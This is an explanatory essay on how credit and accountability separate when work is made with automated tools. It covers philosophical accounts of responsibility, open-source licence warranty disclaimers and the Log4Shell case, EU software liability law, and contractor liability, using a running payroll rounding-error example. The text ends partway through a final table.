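# Credit and accountability for work made with automated tools

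## What credit and accountability are and why they can separate

Credit for a piece of work is recognition that a person or group made all or a valuable part of it. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the work's errors, correct them and bear the consequences. The two usually fall on the same person. A cook who runs a small restaurant, for example, gets both the compliments and the complaints about the meals. But people have long separated the two. Programmers who give software away keep their names on it while declining to guarantee that it works, and companies answer to their customers for work that subcontractors did.

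Automated tools put new strain on the link between credit and accountability, because a person can now sign computer code, a legal brief or a mathematical proof that a machine largely wrote. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) counts responsibility among the familiar concerns of AI ethics and treats authorship and credit as a separate issue that arises because AI systems can imitate human expression.

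Suppose a firm sells a payroll program, and a rounding error in it underpays 400 employees by £10 each, £4,000 in all. Credit is recognition for whatever is good in the program and belongs to whoever made it, while accountability falls on whoever must explain the error, fix it and make up the money. Knowing who deserves credit does not settle who is accountable, or the reverse. For example, the employees could learn which programmer wrote the rounding routine and still not know whom to ask for their £10.

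### The vocabulary, and the trouble with "responsibility"

Answerability, one component of accountability, is the ability to explain and defend a work when questioned. In the payroll case, it belongs to whoever can say why the program rounds the way it does and why nobody noticed. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. A firm that merely ought to apologise is accountable but not liable. Attribution is the visible statement of who or what contributed, such as a byline or a copyright notice. It can be false. If the program's opening screen names a manager who wrote none of it, the manager has the attribution but does not deserve the credit.

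The legal philosopher Antony Duff (2019), in the chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, separates answerability from liability and adds two requirements that matter for any long-lived work. Those who demand an answer must be ready to listen to it, which makes sense only if a good answer could change what happens next. The person must also be able to answer both at the time of the act and at the time of the demand. A programmer who wrote the rounding routine six years ago and has forgotten how it works keeps the credit for it but can no longer explain it.

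People use the one word "responsible" for all of this in everyday speech. The sentence "the firm is responsible for the payroll program" could mean that its staff wrote the program, that it has a duty to maintain it, that its product caused the underpayment, or that it is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes three of these senses: responsibility as obligation, as cause, and as the relation to one's own conduct that makes praise or blame appropriate. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect it. The word also leans towards blame, and English has no phrase "she is to praise for it" to match "she is to blame for it". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* connects the word's first uses instead with governments answering to the people.

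Authorship rules show the problem with blurring credit and accountability. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot "take responsibility" for a paper. In *AI Authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy says this phrase combines the ability to stand behind the conclusions, a claim to credit, exposure to blame, and legal liability. Human co-authors often have only some of these. For example, a specialist in data analysis can earn authorship of a paper whose central hypothesis they barely understand.

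### What earns credit

Whether someone deserves credit for a work depends on what they have already done: whether the work came about through them, and how much skill and effort it took. A contract that a firm signs after its program goes on sale cannot make the firm's lawyer one of the program's authors.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives the most developed account of why skill and effort should count. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. An acorn's growth into an oak has a process and a product, but nobody calls it an achievement. The product need not be valuable. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement because it was difficult. Someone who reaches the same summit by helicopter has achieved hardly anything. Difficulty also varies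 with the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other people.

The competence condition excludes someone who struggles towards a goal while thoroughly confused about what they are doing. It still allows for luck, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as "genuinely creditable to the achiever" even though it needed plenty of luck. But a person earns no credit when luck replaces ability altogether. Duncan Pritchard, in *Achievements, luck and value*, contrasts an Olympic champion who beats a strong field with one who wins the same medal because the rivals could not compete.

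Effort is the weaker half of this account. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the case of a violin virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece without strain. Bradford replies that the piece is still difficult for violinists in general, so the performance counts as an achievement in some contexts, while in others it is nothing special for that player. Arpaly then describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with little practice and no exertion of will. If achievement is valuable because the achiever actually exerts the will, it is hard to see how other poets' struggles could add value to this poet's work. *Not Always Worth the Effort*, a later critique, proposes that an achievement may express any of a range of human capacities, not only the will.

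That amendment fits the way people give credit for work. A veteran who writes a faultless tax calculation in an afternoon deserves at least as much recognition as a novice who spends a month on the same one. Readers and customers also give credit for the quality of the result, which Bradford treats as a further value that some achievements have. Skill and contribution therefore look like firmer conditions for credit than effort, which is a common sign of them. The credit–blame asymmetry is the thesis that AI users can be fully blamed for bad output while earning little credit for good output. A large part of the dispute over it is how closely a powerful tool resembles the helicopter.

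### What creates accountability

Accountability, like credit, may start with something a person did. The best-known analysis of this route to accountability is in Gary Watson's 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility", which replies to Susan Wolf. Wolf had objected to theories on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their "real self". As Shoemaker (2020) retells it in *Responsibility*, her complaint was that, on such theories, we criticise a person the way we might criticise a bent axle for the noise a car makes.

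Watson replied that tracing conduct to a person's values is already a serious judgement. To call a piece of work shoddy or generous is to say something about the person whose ends it expresses. Watson called this attributability. Accountability also involves other people, who make demands and respond adversely when someone fails to meet them. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes that quote the essay at length, gives Watson's reason for separating the two: accountability "involves the idea of liability to sanctions", and sanctions raise a question of fairness that appraisal does not. People must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid sanctions, so control over the outcome matters much more to accountability than to attributability.

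Credit is a matter of attributability. Andrew Eshleman argues in *Worthy of Praise* (2014) that praiseworthiness is not simply the positive counterpart of the blameworthiness that goes with accountability, and that making sense of it requires attributability, Watson's other face of responsibility. If he is right, separating credit from accountability is more than a legal convenience. Admiring a well-made program imposes nothing on its maker, whereas someone who demands £4,000 from the maker imposes a burden and has to justify the demand.

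In commercial life, people regularly become accountable for work they had no hand in, through a promise, a role or a signature. The payroll firm may promise its customers to make good any wrong payment. A finance director may sign off each month's pay run without having seen any of the code. Accountability here is an obligation that someone accepts before anyone knows whether there will be an error, and it requires no finding of fault. Watson's distinction doesn't cover these cases, because on Watson's account a person can be accountable only for conduct that is also attributable to them.

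Watson's fairness condition still helps to explain why such obligations bind. People can avoid a sanction by complying with the rules or by staying out of the practice, and someone who freely signs a guarantee could have stayed out. The condition also shows when a signature is a poor basis for accountability, for example when a junior employee must sign or lose the job.

Accountability is also owed to someone. *Holding others responsible* starts from Watson's remark that a person or group "is responsible to others for something". Anyone who sees the program may admire it, but the duty to repair it is owed to particular people. Their claims may differ, since the employees want their wages and the employer wants a program that works.

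Different people can also meet different parts of the obligation. An insurer that doesn't understand the rounding routine can pay £4,000, while a programmer who can't afford that explains the routine. Anyone who takes on the whole obligation must be able to explain, repair and pay, or to call on others who can.

### Can a firm be accountable?

David Shoemaker's work is directly relevant to the payroll firm, although Shoemaker uses "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) introduced three conceptions of responsibility, and *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019) applies them to companies. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement. It requires the ability, in principle, to answer the question "Why did you do that?", and the fitting responses are approval and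 disapproval. Accountability concerns regard for others. It requires empathy, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

On this view, a company is answerable but not accountable. It can weigh reasons, make decisions, change its policies and, according to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, make promises and be held to them. But it cannot feel what its victims feel, so it cannot acknowledge their anger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, protesters boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt their independent owners. BP still paid more than $42 billion in criminal and civil payments. Shoemaker sets legal responsibility aside as a different subject, but BP's payments show how the 400 employees in the payroll case can get their money from a firm that is incapable of remorse.

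In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, Angela Smith (2012) denies that these three terms name distinct kinds of responsibility. She holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it. On her view, what Shoemaker calls accountability is this same answerability in cases where the person has violated an obligation to others, and attributability without answerability is not a form of responsibility. Smith distinguishes justifying something from explaining it. A person's height has a cause, but nobody can sensibly demand that the person justify it. Similarly, we can explain why a program rounded down by describing how its code works, but we can ask the person who sold it to justify not checking it against real payslips first.

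The dispute matters less for works than for moral psychology. Even on Smith's view, someone can be open to questions without owing compensation, because owing compensation depends on an obligation. The view also implies that a guarantor must justify the decision to vouch for the program, not the rounding error that someone else made.

### Four combinations

Since credit depends on having contributed and accountability may rest on an undertaking alone, a person can have either, both or neither.

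| Combination | Everyday example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and accountability | A baker sells a wedding cake | The baker made the cake, and owes the couple a refund if it is inedible |
| Credit only | A café prints a grandmother's name beside her recipe | She devised the dish, while the café answers to its diners |
| Accountability only | A landlord repairs a boiler that a previous owner installed | The duty comes with the role of landlord |
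| Neither | A courier carries the boxed cake to the wedding | The courier neither baked the cake nor vouched for its taste |

Each entry applies only to a particular matter. The courier, for example, would have to answer for dropping the box. Although the grandmother is otherwise not accountable, the diners could fairly blame her if she knew that a step in the recipe was dangerous and kept quiet, whatever she had agreed with the café.

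### The case for keeping them together

Many people feel that whoever takes the praise should take the blame, and there are serious reasons for this. A programmer who is praised for the payroll program but never hears about the missing £10s has less incentive to test the rounding. An executive who presents the program as a personal triumph risks nothing by doing so if somebody else will be held responsible for its failures. Praise then becomes easy to ask for, and customers learn less from seeing a name on a product.

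An old line of moral theory supports the worry about carelessness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the utilitarian view that praise and blame are justified by their social benefits. Moritz Schlick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking for "the correct point of application of the motive". In his view, reward and punishment belong wherever they will improve conduct.

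The argument from incentives puts accountability on whoever could have prevented the error, which may be the programmer, a tester, or the manager who set the release date. It doesn't tie accountability to credit, which is at most a clue to who had that control. Incentives alone are also an unsafe guide because, as critics of such theories point out, they could justify blaming the innocent if doing so had good effects. Collecting £4,000 from a firm that promised to pay it doesn't raise this problem, because the firm agreed to the bill and paying it doesn't admit fault.

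The complaint that some people claim credit while risking nothing is harder to dismiss. It is strongest when the claimant also controlled the work and made money from it, as with a firm that sells a payroll program under its own name. It is weaker for a volunteer whose only reward is a line in a copyright notice, and for whom a £4,000 bill would be far out of proportion to the credit.

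## Open-source licences: credit without a guarantee

An open-source licence gives anyone permission to use, change and pass on a program's source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The common licences require anyone who passes the code on to keep the author's name with it. They also include a warranty disclaimer, a clause in which the author refuses to guarantee that the code is correct or fit for use.

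### The licence texts

SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software licences, gives the text of the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the software on condition that "all copies or substantial portions" include the copyright notice and the licence itself. A paragraph in capitals provides the software "as is", without any warranty of merchantability (ordinary saleable quality), fitness for a particular purpose, or non-infringement (that it violates nobody else's rights). The authors and copyright holders accept no liability, whether the claim rests on a contract or on tort (a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract). Every copy must carry this paragraph too, so a payroll customer who finds the author's name in a licence file will also find the disclaimer there.

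The copyright notice is a rough record of credit. It names the copyright holder, who may be the programmer's employer, and many projects write only "the contributors". The notice applies to copies and substantial portions of the code, so people can dispute what anyone owes the programmers whose code trained an AI model.

Open Source Initiative's *The 3-Clause BSD License* requires the copyright notice in the source code and in the materials that accompany a compiled program, the form in which most customers receive software. Its third clause forbids using the names of the copyright holder or contributors "to endorse or promote products" without written permission. A firm that sells payroll software containing a volunteer's code must therefore print the volunteer's name in its documentation, but may not use it to promote the program without permission. A respected programmer's name in an advertisement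 would suggest that the programmer vouches for the whole product, which the programmer may never have seen.

The Apache licence addresses the same issues in more detail. Under section 4 of SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), redistributors must keep the attribution notices, pass on the relevant contents of any NOTICE file, and mark the files they have changed. Section 6 gives no permission to use the licensor's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. Section 7 disclaims all warranties and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the work suits them. Section 8 excludes liability for damages but, unlike the MIT text, makes an exception where the law requires liability, for example for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

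Section 9 lets a redistributor sell the missing guarantee. It may charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses), but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the original contributors against any claim made against them because of that promise. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the party that answered for an error has recourse against the maker (the right to recover the cost from whoever caused the error).

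The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is a "copyleft" licence: anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms. In the preamble to *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), the Free Software Foundation recognises that keeping an author's name on a program can hurt the author. Modified versions must therefore be marked as changed, so that users do not blame earlier authors for problems somebody else introduced. Section 15 leaves "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" with the user, who also pays for repairs. Section 16 rules out damages, including for "data being rendered inaccurate", a phrase that could describe a wrong payslip. Both sections apply only as far as the law allows. If a court can't enforce them as written, under section 17 it must apply the local law closest to a complete waiver of liability, unless someone supplied a warranty for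 a fee.

Authors who refuse to guarantee the quality of their code may still make a narrower promise. For instance, people who submit code to the Linux kernel certify under its Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit it.

### Why an author may refuse

The simplest reason for offering no warranty is that the work is a gift. The chipmaker Infineon gives this reason in a licence recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB: "Because the program is licensed free of charge, there is no warranty". Somebody who leaves a box of old tools on the pavement with a sign reading "help yourself" has not agreed to replace a drill that stops working. If givers had to pay for failures, many would stop giving.

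That reason does not cover every case. Large companies publish free code because it brings them customers or sets a standard that suits them, and the GPL's disclaimer applies whether or not anyone paid for the copy. In these cases, the defence of the disclaimer has to rest on what the author and the user could each know.

An author cannot foresee how people will use code that anyone may copy. Suppose a volunteer writes a routine that rounds down to the nearest ten pence, for friends splitting a restaurant bill. It turns £15.86 into £15.80, and nobody minds. But if a payroll firm applies the same routine to an hourly wage of £15.86, an employee who works 167 hours in a month loses about £10. The volunteer does not know that the firm is using the routine or how many people it pays, so cannot price the risk or insure against it. The firm knows its customers and can include the cost of errors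 in what it charges them.

The firm can also read the code, test it against last year's payslips, and decide not to use it. This meets Gary Watson's fairness condition, since the firm had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the loss. Critics can fairly object that this opportunity is often theoretical, because a library usually depends on other libraries, and a commercial program may contain hundreds that nobody at the firm has ever opened. But that is a reason for the firm to budget for testing. Only the firm could test the routine as part of a payroll program, and it saved money by not writing its own.

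The argument does not apply to the 400 employees, who never chose the library and could not have inspected it. Any fair arrangement has to let them claim from someone else.

### The payroll error in a free library

Suppose the volunteer published the rounding routine in a library under the MIT licence, and the payroll firm built it into the program it sells. The firm's name is on the box, and the volunteer's name is in a licence file that comes with the program.

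When the 400 employees are underpaid, they claim the missing wages from their employer, which owes them regardless of any software error. The employer then tries to recover the £4,000 from the payroll firm. The firm pays if it promised correct calculations in the sales contract, but the employer bears the loss if the firm disclaimed responsibility for accuracy and the law allows that.

A firm that has paid usually has no recourse against the volunteer, who sold and promised it nothing and attached a disclaimer to the code. But if the firm bought support for the library from a company that offers a warranty, as section 9 of the Apache licence allows, it can recover from that company whatever the warranty covers. Companies such as Red Hat have built large businesses on supporting software they give away.

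If the employees sued the volunteer directly, the licence would offer less protection than it appears to. The Apache and GPL texts exclude liability "to you", meaning whoever receives the software under the licence, and the employees never received the library. The MIT wording has no such limit, but a notice the employees never saw is a poor defence against them. The volunteer's main protection is the general law. English courts, for example, rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss between people who have had no dealings with each other.

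The firm can correct its own copy the same afternoon, because the MIT licence lets it change the code. The licence doesn't require the firm to send the correction to the volunteer, and if it tells no one about the error, the next firm to adopt the library will underpay people too.

### Log4Shell

A security flaw in Log4j, made public in 2021, strained this division of labour. Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, maintain it under the Apache licence. In 2013 they accepted a user's contribution that let the library look up values over a network while writing a log entry. An attacker who could get a program to log a specially written line of text could make it fetch and run the attacker's code. In the game Minecraft, an attacker could do this by typing the line into the chat.

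Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and it became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell. The volunteers had to repair the library, and they released four new versions before the end of the month because their first fix was incomplete. Every organisation that used Log4j then had to find and replace its copies, many hidden inside products bought from other companies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that a single federal department had spent 33,000 hours on this.

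Much of the public anger was directed at the maintainers. One of them, Volkan Yazıcı, complained on Twitter that people were attacking the team over unpaid work, and over a feature that its members disliked but had kept to avoid breaking older programs. Another, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job and worked on Log4j in his spare time. Some of the richest companies in the world had profited from the library, including Apple and Microsoft, whose products were among those exposed.

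Some firms treated unpaid programmers like contracted suppliers. In January 2022 a very large company sent Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer program curl, a list of questions about Log4j and demanded answers within 24 hours. Curl does not use Log4j, and the company had never paid for the time and expertise that answering such questions takes. Stenberg replied that he would answer once the company signed a support contract.

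The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, put the legal burden on the businesses. In January 2022 it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against the flaw. It cited the credit agency Equifax, which had not fixed a known flaw in another open-source component. That failure exposed the data of 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million.

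The maintainers missed a warning in 2016, when two researchers described this type of attack at the Black Hat security conference. A better-funded team might have realised then that Log4j was vulnerable to it. But the volunteers had nobody paid to look for such flaws, while many of the companies that relied on the library had whole security departments. There is therefore only a weak case for blaming the volunteers, and a fairly strong one for expecting the companies to have checked the library or paid somebody to do it.

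### What a disclaimer leaves in place

A disclaimer limits who can demand money, but it has much less effect on whether an author behaved well. Suppose a user sends the volunteer proof that the rounding routine is underpaying people, and the volunteer ignores it and leaves the download page unchanged. The licence may still protect the volunteer from the £4,000 bill. But a one-line warning would have taken almost no effort, and withholding it is morally like the grandmother's silence about a dangerous step in her recipe. If the volunteer posts the warning and does no more, the next firm to put the routine in a payroll program does so at its own risk.

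Carelessness is harder to judge, because the right standard of care depends on what the author led people to expect. Users don't expect much from a weekend project whose page describes it as untested. An author who advertises "accurate payroll arithmetic" invites people to rely on it, and a warranty disclaimer in the licence doesn't change that. Angela Smith's test of moral responsibility, whether someone is open to demands for justification, is useful here. Both authors can be asked why they published code in that state, but only the weekend project's author can justify it by replying that they wrote the code for themselves and told users so.

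A licence's disclaimer does not excuse sabotage. In January 2022 Marak Squires, who wrote the popular JavaScript libraries colors and faker, published versions that deliberately broke programs depending on them. Squires had earlier complained about large companies relying on free work. That complaint was reasonable and would have justified stopping work on the libraries, but not harming everyone who relied on them, including other volunteers.

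People disagree more about whether popularity alone creates duties. Some users feel that once thousands of firms depend on a library, its author has a duty to keep it working. But that would let strangers impose a job on someone merely by copying what that person gave away. It seems defensible to hold authors to a more modest duty to announce when they give up a project and, where possible, hand it to someone trustworthy. Duff's requirement that a person still be able to answer also counts in favour of an author who has been away from the code for years.

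### What European law adds

Two recent European Union laws hold companies that sell software accountable but largely exempt those who give it away. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty also covers products already on sale. The act's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027. The EU has changed the act since adopting it, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support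 timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026, still gives both dates.

Manufacturers must check the free components they build into their products, including those that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code. If these rules had applied in 2021, companies that shipped Log4j could not have waited for the volunteers to fix it and then kept their own corrections private. A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affected, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. The GPL similarly helps separate old faults from new ones by requiring changes to be marked.

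The act also creates the role of open-source steward. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes a steward as an organisation, such as a foundation or company, that backs an open-source project but does not itself sell it. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and individual contributors to other people's projects have none.

The Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive confirms that software is a product, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was at fault. The recital reproduced by Lexaris excludes "the mere source code of software", which counts as information. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability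 Directive* confirms that free software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects and cannot exclude that liability by contract.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer that sells a product containing a free library | Must check components, handle flaws for at least five years in most cases and report exploited ones; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Compensates people for covered harm, including harm from a defect in the library |
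| Open-source steward | Must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws and incidents; no fines | Exempt for software it supplies outside a commercial activity |
| Unpaid author of a library that earns no money | No manufacturer's duties | Exempt |

How the Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software depends on whether the software is supplied commercially. Charging more for support than it actually costs can make a supply commercial, as can requiring users' personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software. Accepting donations without aiming at a profit does not. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, shows that the boundary is still unsettled for companies that sell one edition of a program and give away another. The Act's English text defines a steward as someone "other than a manufacturer", which suggests that a company cannot be both.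 The Commission's July guidance lets the same company be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one, but it is not binding and the Commission can revise it.

In June, Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the act's deadline and unaware of it. The act allows for voluntary security attestations, which would save manufacturers from each having to check the same library, but Fermigier found no such scheme in place in September. It is also unclear who will pay the maintainers. A manufacturer must send them its fixes but owes them nothing for the years of work it builds on.

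Neither law would help the 400 employees, even if the payroll firm sold its program in the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with weaknesses that attackers can exploit, not errors such as rounding wages down. The Product Liability Directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss such as a missing £10. The Directive leaves claims under national contract law intact, so the employees would still claim their wages from their employer, and the employer would still depend on what the payroll firm had promised.

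## Commercial outsourcing: answering for work that others made

An open-source licence lets a volunteer who publishes a free library keep the credit and decline the accountability. A commercial contract often does the reverse. A bakery that makes biscuits for a supermarket's own brand gets no public credit, and a shopper who breaks a tooth on one complains to the supermarket.

Two contracts produce this result. The bakery sells the biscuits to the supermarket, which sells them to the shopper. The bakery and the shopper have made no promises to each other, and the shopper may never learn that the bakery exists. The supermarket can therefore agree to different terms with its supplier than with its customers, and it can pay the supplier to stay anonymous.

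### Makers without a byline

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains that when an employee writes something as part of their regular duties, the employer is its author as well as its owner under U.S. law. English law also gives the copyright to the employer, but the employee remains the author.

An outside contractor's work is harder for a firm to claim. It counts as made for hire only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as translations, atlases and parts of films, and both sides have signed an agreement that it is made for hire. Computer programs are not among the nine, so a firm that hires an American contractor to write payroll code usually needs a separate transfer of the copyright, and the contractor is still the legal author. Some disputes are about whether the maker was an employee. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the US Supreme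 Court held that a sculptor who worked in his own studio with his own tools was not an employee, although the charity that commissioned the sculpture had supplied the idea.

Legal authorship determines who may sell or license a work. It is a poor guide to who deserves credit, because a company can be the legal author of a program that none of its directors could read.

Ghostwriters agree to give up credit for their work. They interview a public figure and draft the memoir for a fee, and they often promise not to reveal their role. Some prefer to go uncredited. J. R. Moehringer, who wrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's *Open* (2009), turned down Agassi's offer of a credit. The person on the cover usually promises the publisher that the book libels nobody and has to defend its stories in interviews, which is hard for anyone who has not read the manuscript closely. The basketball player Charles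 Barkley complained of being misquoted in his own autobiography. Publishers and readers of celebrity memoirs tolerate ghostwriting, but medical journals treat an undisclosed writer behind a professor's paper as misconduct.

### Outward and inward accountability

The client owes outward accountability to its customers and anyone else the work affects, while the contractor owes inward accountability to the client. In an 1881 case about a contractor whose digging had removed the support from a neighbour's land, the judge Lord Blackburn explained that someone with a legal duty may hire a contractor to perform it and may bargain for an indemnity, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured". The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) quotes this passage.

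The two businesses negotiate the inward terms. In a warranty, the contractor promises that the work will meet a certain standard, such as calculating wages correctly, and breaks the contract if the work falls short. In an indemnity, the contractor agrees to repay the client for what it has to pay out if a specified thing goes wrong. If the contract contains neither, English law still implies a promise to work with reasonable care and skill. The client must then show that the contractor was careless, which is harder than showing that the wages are wrong.

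These terms protect the client only as far as the contractor can pay. In August 2018, two door supervisors outside a Wetherspoon pub in Guildford restrained a customer, Stephanus Burger, so violently that they dislocated his hip. They worked for a security contractor, Risk Solutions. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (2026), the contractor had agreed to manage its own staff, carry public liability insurance and indemnify Wetherspoon for the staff's conduct. By the time of the trial, Risk Solutions no longer existed and there was no valid insurance.

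The trial judge ordered Wetherspoon to pay Burger £69,775.50, but the High Court overturned the order in 2025. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in June 2026, leaving Burger with nothing. In English law, a business is not normally liable for wrongs committed by the staff of a truly independent contractor. Lord Justice Bean accepted the result "with regret" and added that Wetherspoon's stance had not enhanced its reputation.

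Luminar, a nightclub operator, lost a similar case in 2006. Its doormen also worked for a contractor, but they wore Luminar's uniform and took detailed orders from its manager. Wetherspoon's contract had left control of the door staff with Risk Solutions and required them to wear badges naming the contractor.

*Burger* shows that hiring someone does not automatically create outward accountability. The client must have promised something to the person harmed, or the law must impose a duty that the client cannot delegate.

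### Duties that a client cannot hand over

The simplest source of a duty to answer for others' work is a promise to customers. English courts normally read a business's promise to do work carefully as covering anyone it uses to do that work. A builder who agrees to rewire a house must therefore answer to the owner for a subcontracted electrician's careless work.

A "non-delegable duty" is a legal duty that remains with a party even when it properly gives the work to somebody else. *Woodland* is the leading English case. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex. Direct Swimming Services, a business the council had hired, supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The council argued that it was not liable for a contractor's negligence, and two lower courts accepted this before the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously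 for the girl.

Lord Sumption's judgment limits the duty to a narrow set of relationships. The victim must be especially vulnerable or dependent, as children, patients and prisoners are, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant performs its task. The defendant must have given a contractor part of the task it took on, together with control over the victim, and the contractor must have performed that part negligently. A school is therefore liable for the negligence of a swimming teacher it brings in, but not normally for that of a zoo its pupils visit.

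Lady Hale tested the rule on three imaginary pupils, all hurt through carelessness in a swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, so she can rely on a contract. Belinda's state school employs its own swimming staff and is liable for them as their employer. Clara's state school uses a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, Clara would be the only one who could not sue her school, because of a staffing arrangement that no parent would have thought to ask about.

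The duty doesn't extend to services that a client has only undertaken to arrange. A school that undertakes only to arrange a taxi home, for example, isn't liable for the driver's negligence if it chose the firm with care. Businesses that describe themselves as arranging a service instead of providing it are trying to limit their liability in the same way. In Australia the duty has grown. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) reports a High Court ruling in February that an institution can breach the duty through a delegate's deliberate wrongdoing, in that case a priest's sexual assault of a child in 1969.

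Under the apparent-manufacturer rule in product liability law, a client that presents itself as the maker of a product by putting its name on it is liable for defects as if it had made the product. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a 2022 case about a Philips-branded coffee machine made by a subsidiary that the rule applies because the company is using its reputation to make the product more attractive to buyers.

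The same court broadened the rule in December 2024. An Italian driver's airbag had failed in a crash in 2001, and Ford Italia, which had distributed the car, objected that a German company had built it. Ford Italia had not put the badge on the car either, but the Court of Justice held that sharing the name on the badge could be enough to make it liable as the producer. The driver may claim the full amount from either company, because otherwise a distributor could send customers to a manufacturer they might never have heard of. *Suppliers sharing names with producers* (2025) notes that national law may then let the distributor recover the money from the manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive keeps similar wording and extends it to software, according to MHC's *The Product Supplier as a Producer under the EU Product Liability Directive*. A company that puts its own brand on a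 contractor's program will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that somebody else wrote it.

Financial regulators also stop firms from passing their duties to suppliers. Under the European Union's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA, 2022), banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy in computing services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their legal obligations. One supplier of connectivity services questioned whether it had to accept the contract terms that DORA requires, since another EU cybersecurity law already covered it. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, replied that a financial firm cannot delegate its responsibility, and pointed to the audit and access rights that DORA requires in certain contracts.

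### The payroll error in a contractor's code

Suppose the payroll firm had paid a contractor to write the rounding routine instead of taking it from a free library. The firm sells the finished program under its own name, and the same rounding fault leaves the 400 employees £10 short.

As before, the employees claim the £4,000 from their employer. They have no contract with the payroll firm and have never heard of the contractor. In *Underpaid or overpaid workers*, Dobson (2026) describes delayed pay at the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis after a change of computer system, and quotes the employment lawyer Jeffrey Adams: "From an employee's perspective, the reason doesn't really matter."

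In Britain, an employment tribunal can order an employer to repay an unlawful deduction from wages, but a shortfall caused by the employer's own error of computation does not count as a deduction. XpertHR's *Wages Act* summarises a 1994 case in which the appeal tribunal decided that this exception does not cover a misreading of what the employment contract allows. A rounding fault looks more like a real error of computation, so the employees might need to sue for breach of contract instead. The employer owes them the money in either case. If the rounding had taken anyone below the minimum wage, the employer would also have had to answer to the tax authority, since HMRC's *About National Living Wage and the National Minimum Wage checks* states that employers are responsible for paying the correct rate.

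American payroll taxes work similarly. An employer that sends the tax money to a payroll company still owes the tax, plus penalties and interest, if the company fails to pass it on, according to the IRS's *Outsourcing payroll duties*. Brightmine's *IRS Outlines Proactive Steps When Outsourcing Payroll Functions* adds that the employer remains responsible for the penalties even if the payroll company compensates it.

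Once the payroll firm has reimbursed the employer under the sales contract, it looks to the contractor. How much it recovers depends on their contract and on what went wrong. If the contractor charged a £3,000 fee, the loss might fall in any of these ways:

| Situation | Contractor pays | Payroll firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor gave a full indemnity and can pay | £4,000 | Nothing |
| The contract caps the contractor's liability at the fee | £3,000 | £1,000 |
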